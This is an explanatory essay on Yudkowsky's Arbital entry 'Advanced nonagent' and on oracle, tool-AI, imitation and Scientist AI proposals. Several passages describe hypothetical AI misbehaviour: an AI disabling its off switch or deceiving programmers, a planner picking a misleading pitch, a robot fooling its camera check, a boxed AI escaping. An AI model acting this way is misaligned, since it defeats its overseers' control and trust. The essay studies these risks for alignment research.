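# Arbital's "Advanced nonagent" page: can a powerful AI avoid being an agent?

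## What is the Arbital page, and what does it mean by an agent?

*Advanced nonagent*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a short entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that ran from 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The entry, last edited on 8 June 2016, is about AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that it would be a good idea to run. It discusses programs that think powerfully but do only part of what an agent does. An agent, in this sense, observes the world, models it, predicts the results of its possible actions, picks the action whose results it prefers, and acts. A program that skipped or changed one of these steps might keep most of the usefulness and lose much of the danger. People had proposed such programs before, and a public dispute over "tool AI", software that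 advises without acting, dates from 2012. Yudkowsky claims that these proposals tend to fail in one of two ways. Either nobody can separate the unwanted part of agency from the rest in practice, or the separation works and leaves an AI that is safe but useless. He says a sensible proposal is hard to find, but doesn't say it is impossible. He supports his claim with a few imagined cases and offers no experiments or proof.

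### Arbital and its afterlife

Yudkowsky pitched Arbital to the programmer Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he turned the idea down after finding that nearly all earlier attempts to map knowledge online were defunct. He changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They wanted a better Wikipedia, where each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange pages in a sequence suited to what a reader already knew. They most wanted to explain AI safety, but doubted that a site full of AI safety articles, mostly by one person, would ever attract general readers.

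MIRI's staff got a private version of Arbital at the end of 2015, but many months passed before they gradually began to use it. In April 2016 Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the team, which shifted its main effort to explaining mathematics. *Advanced nonagent* reached its final form in June 2016. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular contributors and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came through Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem. This small audience may partly explain why the entry reads like a working note for colleagues, and why a newcomer has to look up nearly every term in other entries.

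Arbital never attracted enough writers. The team tried turning the site into a place for debate. Rogstad and Zolayvar left in 2017, and by the end of that year Andreev had given up. He shut down the company and arranged to hand the software to MIRI.

The website stayed up but decayed until nobody could open an account and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and colleagues announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had worked with MIRI to move the public content to LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The same day Ruby and RobertM published *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a reading list of 38 numbered items from the import. *Advanced nonagent* is not on the list, although its parent entry appears twice. Ruby and RobertM add that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection,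 so the omission doesn't show what he thinks of the piece.

### The standard agent

A man deciding whether to cycle or take the bus to a job interview goes through Yudkowsky's five steps. He observes dark clouds and sees on his phone that buses are running late. He builds a model from this and what he already knew, and puts the chance of rain at 60%. He forecasts that cycling will get him there on time but probably wet, while the bus will keep him dry but has a 30% chance of making him late. He chooses according to how much he cares about each of these results, then carries out the choice. The steps form a loop because he keeps observing. If it starts to rain while he is unlocking the bicycle, he revises his model and may reconsider the bus.

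The fourth step has some mathematics in it. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Say the man gives 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to arriving wet and on time, and 0 to arriving late. Neither option guarantees a result, so he needs a way to score gambles, and the usual one is expected utility. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it:

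$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Cycling scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 and the bus scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, so he cycles. If the drops convince him that rain is certain, the score for cycling falls to 6 and he takes the bus.

His choice depends on how strongly he prefers each outcome as well as on their order. If he hated being wet a little more and gave that outcome 4 instead of 6, the three outcomes would stay in the same order, but cycling would score 6.4 and the bus would win. For this reason Yudkowsky, in *Standard agent properties* (2015), requires an agent's preferences to be quantitative, so that they can be combined with probabilities. Only the relative gaps between the numbers matter. As Arbital's *Utility function* explains, an agent would behave identically if someone doubled all its utilities or added 5 to each. The agent wants the outcomes themselves, not utility,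 and the theory has no connection with utilitarianism. An agent's choices only have to fit a utility function; the agent doesn't have to store one. We can therefore describe a system as an agent without having found anything inside it that looks like a list of goals.

Arbital justifies describing agents this way with a group of mathematical results called coherence theorems. They show that anyone whose choices fit no consistent utility function must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would do at least as well whatever happened and better in some cases. *Expected utility agent*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, cites famous experiments in which people make exactly this kind of mistake, so the man with the bicycle is only approximately an agent. Machines will fall short too. In *Standard agent properties*, Yudkowsky grants that a real agent has limited computing power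 and cannot examine every possible action, so it cannot fully maximize expected utility except in very simple cases. He also allows an agent's sensing, thinking and acting to be spread over many places, so a program running in several data centers could qualify as easily as a robot.

### Consequentialist cognition

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* covers the third and fourth steps, forecasting and then choosing by the forecast. A system reasons this way when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. A burglar picking the easiest window is a consequentialist in Arbital's sense. A summary on Arbital divides the ability into four parts: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions whose predicted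 outcomes rank high, and outputting those actions. A planner can also search in reverse, by backward chaining. It starts from the result it wants, works out what would bring that about, then what would bring *that* about, and continues until it reaches something it can do now.

A chess program that searches far ahead meets this definition. It forecasts its opponent's replies and selects a move for what the move will lead to many turns later. But it forecasts only what happens on the board, while human plans can cross many subjects. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives the car to the supermarket for milk. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts this with animals. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and come up with a stronger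 dam built like a honeycomb. An AI that could learn many subjects and plan across them would differ in kind from a chess program, even if the basic operation were the same.

Chess also shows what strong planning looks like from outside. An onlooker can describe a weak program by its habits, such as trying to hold the center. Arbital says this stops working as the program passes human level, because no habit takes priority over winning. Rogstad was not quite sure. In a comment on the page, he imagined two superhuman programs, one daring and one defensive, that an expert could tell apart. The two views seem compatible, because many positions offer several equally good moves, and a program can show a style in choosing among them as long as this never makes it lose a game.

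Some systems get the results of planning without planning, which Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialism. It is fair to say that spiders weave webs because the webs catch prey, but natural selection doesn't forecast anything. It kept the DNA that had built successful spiders in the past. A program that learns to play the video game Pong may work similarly. It doesn't need a model of what will happen if the paddle goes up, and may just repeat the kinds of moves that won before.

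Habit-driven systems and planners respond differently when the world changes. Natural selection did not respond at once when humans took up birth control, because human genes reflect what led to offspring in the ancestral environment. If someone reversed the controls in Pong, a player with learned habits would keep losing until new experience reshaped those habits. A planner that knew about the reversal could correct for it on the first move. A habit-driven system has to meet a problem, or something like it, before it gets good at solving it. It can still be harmful, since past selection can produce self-protection as readily as planning can, as when animals run from predators.

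### Where usefulness turns into danger

According to Arbital, humans are capable enough to be dangerous because they can imagine a future and engineer a way to reach it. Most of an advanced AI's impact would come from the same ability, or from some other way of solving the same problems. This is why alignment researchers would like to limit consequentialism, but they find that doing so also limits what the AI can accomplish.

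The standard example is resistance to shutdown. Imagine an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its model of the world includes the computer it runs on and that computer's off switch. It predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone presses the switch, and more if the switch no longer works. It ranks futures by the number of paperclips in them, so it disables the switch or hides whatever might make its operators want to press it. It needs no fear of death to do this. Almost any other goal could lead to the same behavior, which is why it is called a convergent instrumental strategy. Deceiving the programmers and building further agents to help are two others. Forbidding these strategies one at a time may achieve little, because the next-best route to a goal often closely resembles the blocked one.

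Planning alone does not produce this behavior. The chess program plans deeply but does not resist being turned off, because its model of the world doesn't include an off switch. *Advanced agent properties* names two abilities that an AI would need. One is planning that crosses from one subject to another. The other is what Arbital calls big-picture strategic awareness, which includes knowing that it is a computer program and that people can turn it off. A designer might therefore try to withhold that knowledge without limiting the planning, but an AI with a general ability to learn new subjects could find out about the switch for itself.

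Arbital uses "advanced" as an informal label for a machine intelligence powerful enough that alignment problems begin to apply to it, or that it could decisively affect world events. The label has no exact threshold or list of necessary and sufficient conditions, because an AI could become powerful by several routes. It might learn subjects that nobody built into it, understand people well enough to manipulate them, or devise strategies that its makers did not foresee. The vagueness is deliberate. Arbital suggests that if a machine is building a Dyson sphere (a structure that encloses a star to collect its energy), it hardly matters whether a philosopher would call it intelligent.

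One reader, commenting under the entry, objected that Arbital seemed to switch between treating extremely powerful agents as the important cases and locating the trouble in systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The objection also applies to nonagents, because whether a program can manage without planning presumably depends on how much its builders ask of it, and the term "advanced" leaves that unspecified.

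### Pivotal tasks

The standard for usefulness is clearer and very high. A nonagent would be worth having only if it "still did something pivotal," in Yudkowsky's words, while being safer. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. When Yudkowsky wrote, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, and the entry says researchers narrowed it to good events in late 2021. His sentence makes sense only for good events. A pivotal task, then, is one whose completion would greatly and lastingly improve humanity's chances of surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

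The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs that outperform every human at every cognitive problem. Dealing continues until a red ace (a good outcome) or a black ace (a catastrophe) turns up, or some other card stops the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Arbital counts curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as ordinary cards, which are not pivotal however valuable they are in themselves.

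One of its positive examples is an AI with limited powers that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them more than a year of thinking time every hour. The copies might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world.

Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are at the other extreme, and Arbital grants that both are perfectly safe. So when Yudkowsky warns that a nonagent may be "safe but useless", the warning could apply to a program that answers questions for millions of people and earns its makers a fortune. Anyone who expects safety to come from many modest improvements, none of them decisive, has grounds to reject that standard of usefulness. They would then need a separate reason to call such a program useless.

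## What counts as an advanced nonagent, and how does it differ from an oracle or a task-directed AGI?

Yudkowsky uses "advanced nonagent", or "advanced pseudoagent", for a "cognitively powerful program" that does only part of what an agent does. Google Maps plans a route and leaves the driving to someone else, but it isn't cognitively powerful enough to qualify. The definition doesn't specify which of the five steps must be missing, or how many. It is also looser than it sounds, since both of his examples keep most of the loop and change how the program chooses its output instead of simply leaving a step out.

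He calls the word "pseudoagent" a bit awkward and expects people to keep saying "imitation-based agents" for systems that are pseudoagents by his definition. He wanted a name for the general idea and wasn't trying to reserve "agent" for "100% real pure agents", so a system's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a nonagent.

### The planning oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI intended only to answer questions. Yudkowsky imagines one that people ask for a plan, such as one to save as many lives as possible. It prints the plan that would do best if its operators decided to carry it out. It doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so or try to influence their decision.

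Two formulas give the difference exactly. An ordinary agent whose only action was to print a plan would choose the plan π₀ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi_0)]$$

The planning oracle chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi_0), \text{HumansObeyPlan}]$$

Here 𝔼 is the expected value and U is the utility. The "do" notation comes from the mathematics of causation and distinguishes making something happen from learning that it happened. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. So do(π₀) means that the program counts only what printing the plan would cause. The extra term in the oracle's formula means that it assumes people obey.

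Suppose city officials ask for a plan to reduce road deaths, and a plan that nobody follows is worth 0. Plan A bans private cars. It would work very well, but the officials would probably reject it. Plan B lowers the speed limit, which would do less good but is easy to accept. Plan C is the same car ban with a misleading sales pitch. If followed, it is worth slightly less than Plan A because misled officials would carry it out a little worse.

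| Plan | Worth if followed | Chance that people follow it | Agent's score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: car ban | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 100 |
| B: lower speed limit | 60 | 0.90 | 54 | 60 |
| C: car ban, misleading pitch | 95 | 0.95 | 90.25 | 95 |

The agent multiplies each plan's worth by the chance that people follow it. It picks C because the dishonest pitch raises that chance enough to outweigh its drawbacks, not because the agent values lying for its own sake. The oracle leaves out the chance that people follow the plan, so it picks A.

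The drawback is that the officials will probably reject A, so the oracle's answer is worth only 20 on average, when an honest proposal to lower the speed limit would have been worth 54. The officials could get around this by asking again and ruling out car bans. The formula also gives no credit for making a good plan easy to accept by honest means, such as explaining it well. It doesn't forbid manipulation either. If the misleading pitch did no damage, A and C would tie at 100, and the oracle could choose either the honest version or the misleading one.

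Another plan, D, closes so many streets that crashes almost stop. The utility function counts deaths in crashes but not deaths of patients whom an ambulance can't reach, so it gives D a score of 120 and the oracle recommends D. Removing the incentive to persuade doesn't correct the utility function. If the officials notice the problem and would follow D only one time in ten, the agent scores D at 12 and picks another plan, but the oracle still ranks D first. The officials' protection is that they can refuse D and that the oracle has no incentive to hide the harm, though it has no incentive to point it out either.

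Mistakes like this occur in practice. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* passes on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to bring that about. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked on camera as if it were in the slot. Someone had to notice the problem before the team could fix it, which the commenter thought they had done by adding data on the robot's joint positions.

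One could also describe the planning oracle as breaking the loop at the fifth step, because people rather than the machine carry out the plan. Yudkowsky mentions this description but calls it more of a metaphor. Without the change to the fourth step, printing a plan would be the machine's way of acting, and the machine would choose its words for their effect on the reader.

### What does it mean to suppose that people obey?

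The oracle could treat obedience as evidence about the world, and so consider only the circumstances in which people would actually follow the plan. Or it could assume that people carry out the plan regardless, and keep its beliefs about everything else.

Treating obedience as evidence can rank plans differently from treating it as a stipulation. Suppose the city can build a metro or lower the speed limit, and the economy is equally likely to boom or slump. The metro would be worth 100 in a boom but only 10 in a slump, because the money would run out halfway. The officials would build it only in a boom. Lowering the speed limit is worth 60 either way. If we treat obedience as evidence, the assumption that the officials build the metro implies a boom, so the metro scores 100 and ranks first. If we stipulate obedience, a slump is still as likely as a boom, so the metro scores 55 and ranks second.

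Both ways of treating obedience have drawbacks. An oracle that treats it as evidence will favor plans that people would adopt only when things were going well anyway. An oracle that treats it as a stipulation will rate the metro lower because of a half-dug tunnel that the officials would never have started. Yudkowsky puts "do" around the plan but not around the obedience, so read literally, his notation treats obedience as evidence. His verbal description, "assuming that the human operators decide to carry out the plan", fits either reading.

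Arbital's list of unsolved problems includes even getting a machine to treat a supposition as only a supposition, under the name "epistemic-only hypotheticals". If someone asks an AI how it might in principle paint all the world's cars pink, the AI should describe a way without starting to plan how to persuade its actual programmers to paint things pink.

### An oracle that assumes nobody is listening

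Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the opposite. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. With some small probability, the system hides an answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic grader later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only afterwards. Because the oracle gets no reward for answers that people see, it can't gain anything by influencing them.

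The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to report the true expected value. A common one is −(F − o)², which penalizes the squared error. To maximize its reward, the oracle reports 𝔼(F | E), its expectation of F given an erasure.

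This resembles the planning oracle's formula with a different supposition, but it is much easier to build. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected grade if one happens. No answer can change the probability of an erasure, so the oracle can raise its expected reward only by improving the grade. The same method can't produce a planning oracle. If the city rewarded its planner only when the officials followed the plan, the expected reward would be the probability that they followed it multiplied by the plan's worth. Those products are the agent's scores of 20, 54 and 90.25, so the misleading pitch would again score highest.

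The counterfactual oracle may not be a nonagent. Armstrong and O'Rourke model it as an ordinary maximizer of expected reward, so it can go through the whole loop. Its reward keeps it from manipulating its readers, provided it can't tamper with the grader.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed the result, so that the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody saw its prediction, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions. For the best company, the right answer to the counterfactual question is 25, but publishing that answer raises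 the profit to 32.5.

Such an oracle is therefore most useful for questions whose answers don't change much when people hear them. The automatic grader must also be able to settle the questions. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Comparing plans is even harder, because a plan that nobody reads normally has no effect.

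### Imitating a person

In Yudkowsky's other example, the AI skips the third and fourth steps, forecasting and choosing, and instead tries to output what a particular human would output. Arbital's *Imitation-based agent* credits the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who meant it as the starting point for larger schemes in which AIs imitate a human who already has AI help.

An AI that imitated the man choosing between the bicycle and the bus would observe the dark clouds and the late buses, use its model of how he behaves, and cycle because he probably would. It could do this without comparing the expected utilities of the two journeys or wanting the job. A nonagent can therefore act directly in the world, unlike an oracle.

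Arbital gives two reasons for interest in this design. Supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples of correct output, makes "do what this person would do" much easier to specify than a goal. Imitation might also remove bad behavior that comes from pursuing goals, when the person being imitated would clearly never behave that way. For example, an office worker doesn't normally disable the building's off switches to get more work done.

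Yudkowsky makes an exception for some forecasting, because the imitator may need to predict consequences to guess what the person would do. In freak weather, for example, it might have to work out how wet the man would get. It might also copy a human way of thinking that involves imagining results and choosing between them. Yudkowsky still thinks the name "pseudoagent" is fair, although one of the failures he imagines starts from this exception.

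Imitative AIs belong to a wider category that Christiano calls act-based agents. In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he also applies the term to AIs that learn what a user wants in the short term rather than the user's long-term values.

### The loop, the goal and the chain of command

An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can learn and work across many subjects. Arbital's classification of AGIs draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division into oracles, genies and sovereigns. A genie, which Arbital calls a task-directed AGI, carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A sovereign, which Arbital calls an autonomous AGI, pursues long-term goals in the world by itself. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes an autonomous AGI as "intended to neither require nor accept further direction".

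Whether a system is a nonagent depends on which steps of the loop it performs. Whether it is task-directed depends on how limited its goals are, and whether it is autonomous depends on how much direction it accepts. Giving an AI less freedom therefore doesn't by itself make it less of an agent. Yudkowsky calls autonomy an "entirely separate concept" from agency and denies that people who talk about agents want AIs wandering the world under their own drives.

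| System | Loop | Goal | Direction from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AGI | Complete | Long-term | None once it is running |
| AI that paints cars on request | Complete | Limited | Takes one order at a time |
| Planning oracle | Choice altered | Can be open-ended | People decide whether to act |
| Imitation-based agent | Forecast and choice replaced | To match a person's behavior | Depends on whom it copies |

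Oracles can be more or less like agents. Arbital's *Oracle* makes them a subtype of genies, under task-directed AGI, and defines them by what they are supposed to do, which is answer questions safely and do nothing else. The definition leaves open how they arrive at the answers, as Bostrom did. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of his chapter on these types, an oracle might be a tool that isn't much like an agent, or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

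Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", is a full agent of this kind. They assume that it would escape if it could, and try to make it safe by limiting it to a short list of harmless answers, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". Yudkowsky's planning oracle, by contrast, departs from the loop, but saving as many lives as possible isn't a limited goal, so it fits awkwardly in the category where Arbital puts oracles.

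The typology has other problems. Arbital says that the list isn't exhaustive, and it has no separate entry for nonagents. It lists oracles as their own type but also, in the entry on task-directed AGI, as a subtype of another type. The line between accepting direction and acting on one's own preferences can also blur, because an AI might prefer to do what people tell it.

Several readers disliked the names. One commenter on Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* said that "task AI" makes people think of a system without autonomy, although it apparently means an agent with limited goals that may or may not be autonomous. Another pointed out that "oracle" already has a precise meaning in the theory of computation: a black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one that no computer could solve.

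Christiano raised a more fundamental objection under Arbital's entry. He wrote that if a genie is an AI that relies on people to see which short-term steps serve their long-term aims, then every act-based agent is a genie. Yudkowsky replied that a genie carries out short-term goals that its programmers have actually chosen, and doesn't work out for itself which goals they would choose. Christiano thought this restriction would add little safety and impose a great burden, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. Yudkowsky thought it would add much more safety, since he expected predicting human wishes reliably to be far harder than carrying out a cautious request.

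### Why aim for an AI with limited goals?

Arbital offers several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than an autonomous one. It can ask its user questions before and during a job, if it recognizes when an instruction is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the job, so its designers can limit its abilities. The job also ends, and it may be easier to explain "cure cancer", including that the patients should survive, than to explain everything that people value. Even so, Arbital suggests that building a task-directed AGI instead might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

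Even a limited goal is hard to write down. Arbital uses the Disney cartoon where Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal is limited in space and time, and no outcome scores higher than 1. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability slightly, so a broomstick that maximizes expected utility keeps pouring.

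A better rule would accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which lets the broomstick stop. But flooding the workshop also meets that standard, so the rule permits the disaster without requiring it. Arbital notes that an AI under such a rule might also rewrite itself as a maximizer, since that would meet the standard too.

Yudkowsky nevertheless advises people to think about autonomous AGI first. According to Arbital, he worries that anyone who starts with limited tasks will dismiss some problems too early. He would rather list every problem an autonomous AI raises, then check which ones a task-directed design makes easier.

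Task-directed AGI is worse than autonomous AGI in one respect, which Arbital calls moral hazard. Its users may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they control it, whereas with an autonomous AGI the temptation falls mainly on the developers, before it is finished. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the example of users who declare themselves God-Emperors, and warns that overseers would face the same temptation. It suggests that programmers and overseers should both have to agree before the AI carries out a task. This requirement has to hold in practice, because the programmers' veto would be worth little if the overseers could have the technology rebuilt in a month to obey only them.

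Changing the loop doesn't remove this danger. A planning oracle has no incentive to manipulate the officials who consult it, but it would give equally good plans to officials who wanted to rig an election. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom makes the same point about oracles in general, that people might misuse one even if it works as intended.

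## Would an AI that only answers questions or states probabilities be safe and useful?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps isn't designed to get drivers to follow its advice, so deceiving them would serve no purpose. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument from his longer critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI.

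According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. He argued that programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. His tool would have no wants at all, unlike a hostile mind locked in a box. He thought it might even help people solve the safety problem.

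Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He accepted that such a program, which he called a planning oracle, might be the best design, but he doubted that it would be as simple or as safe as it sounded. Programmers have good methods for finding routes on a road map, but finding a short solution to a Rubik's Cube is much harder, even though anyone can work out what a sequence of turns will do. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code. Karnofsky's first step would therefore require most of the abilities that make an AI powerful.

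Explaining a plan is also hard. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it may be a tree of billions of positions. If programmers insist on plans that users can understand, the program has to model its users and choose explanations by how they affect those users. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

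The planning oracle in *Advanced nonagent* provides part of what Karnofsky wanted, because it gains nothing by persuading people. Finding a good plan would still require original research, and explaining the plan would still be a problem.

### An agent that can only print text

Yudkowsky imagines someone who builds a complete agent, lets it only print text, and tells users to treat the text as suggestions. The AI still runs the whole loop, though the builder thinks the loop is broken because nothing happens until a person acts. Printing is the AI's way of acting, and its readers are part of the world it models. It prints whatever text it expects to lead to the outcome it prefers, as the agent in the road-deaths example did when it picked the misleading pitch.

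The conclusion follows from the assumptions. But Yudkowsky doesn't show that every question-answering program must choose its output by expected utility, and Karnofsky had said his tool wouldn't. So the example counts against confining an agent to text, but not against every AI that communicates only in text.

Chatbots are an intermediate case. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the Montreal AI safety organization LawZero, attributes their sycophancy to training that rewards them for pleasing people. A chatbot could learn to flatter without planning to, just as a Pong program can learn winning moves without forecasting anything. Training would still have selected its answers partly for their effect on readers.

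### Choosing the next thought

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI only computes and reports probabilities. If engineers gave it ten minutes to estimate a bridge's chance of surviving a flood, it could simulate the water, read old inspection reports or study similar bridges. If it chose the simulation because it predicted that this would improve its estimate most, it would be using consequentialist cognition on its own thoughts. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI without this ability either never develops into a capable system or loses to rivals that have it, and he calls the result "safe but useless, much like a rock".

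A program with limited time has to choose which computations to run, but it could do this by following a fixed rule, such as reading the inspection reports first, or by relying on habits from training. Yudkowsky introduces the failure with the words "it turns out" and doesn't argue in the entry that rules and habits would be too weak. He had written in 2008 that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted that passage and found it vague.

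Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, offers more support. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collects research in which programs learn better by choosing what to compute and which examples to study. Suppose a program must find the load at which a cable snaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it learns from tests at random loads, it needs roughly 1/ε tests to get within a small error ε. If it picks each load itself, it can always test the middle of the remaining range, and needs only about

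$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For an error of 0.001, that is about 10 tests instead of 1,000.

This is a large gain, but halving a range is a fixed rule, and the program needs no preference about what happens in the world. Much of Gwern's evidence is similar. Attention mechanisms, for example, make a neural network more capable by letting it focus on the relevant parts of its input, but they don't give it the awareness of its own situation that makes an off switch matter to an AI. The evidence shows that choosing computations is useful. Yudkowsky's trade-off also requires that the useful kind of choosing brings the dangerous kind with it, which these examples don't show.

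### The box that proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses usefulness in an unfinished dialogue. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, running the AI inside three layers of simulation, and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer people toward building another hostile AI.

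Alice then limits the AI to proving theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms are enough to derive nearly all of mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI sends a proof to a separate checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but says the system is now useless.

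The box is a little less safe than Bob thinks, and perhaps more useful. The checker rules out a false 1, but the AI can still produce a 0 by withholding a proof. A commenter warned that an AI can cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. The same commenter noted that people could combine one-bit answers to get a longer one. They could ask whether a problem has a solution beginning with 1, then ask about the next digit, and recover a 1,000-digit solution in about 1,000 questions. They could then get any design they could specify precisely enough for a checker.

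Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that her box could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but he expects it to advance MIRI's work by only a week or a month, because MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. AI has since made some of the progress Alice hoped for. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that programs that generate and score large numbers of candidate solutions have improved the known bounds on problems that had been open for decades. This supports Alice about mathematics, but it doesn't test Bob's estimate for MIRI.

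It doesn't test the box either, because people can read published solutions and use their ideas. When a computer checks an AI's proof, people can accept the theorem without trusting the AI. The check doesn't show that the theorem answers the question they meant to ask, or that the result will make anyone safer. Such checks also work only where a program can determine whether an answer is correct. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

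Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. This would help with the part of the work MIRI found hard, but Bob objects that it would also give the AI many ways to influence how people design future AIs.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a predictor that would do far more than Alice's box. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. One part, the world model, produces theories that might explain the available data. The other part, the inference machine, uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. After seeing data D, the system gives each theory T a weight according to Bayes' rule:

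$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The first factor measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second favors short theories and halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then an average over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

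Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally likely. One gives a 20% chance of serious harm and the other gives none. The system should answer 10%, whereas a program that used only the second theory would report no danger.

The system would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true. If a character in a story threatens to resist shutdown, the system would have to explain why someone wrote the threat, and would not practice making threats itself.

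Bengio and colleagues think an AI can escape human control only if it is intelligent, can act, and pursues goals. They plan to build an intelligent AI that has no goals and can act only by stating probabilities.

They answer the charge of uselessness partly by showing how a predictor could help to choose experiments. It would favor those that people could expect to reduce their uncertainty about the theories most:

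$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(T \mid D, e, o)\big]$$

Here e is the experiment, o is its result, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty. An experiment removes the whole bit if the theories predict opposite results, and nothing if they predict the same result. People would decide whether to run the experiment. The system could also serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI's proposed action if the probability of harm was too high.

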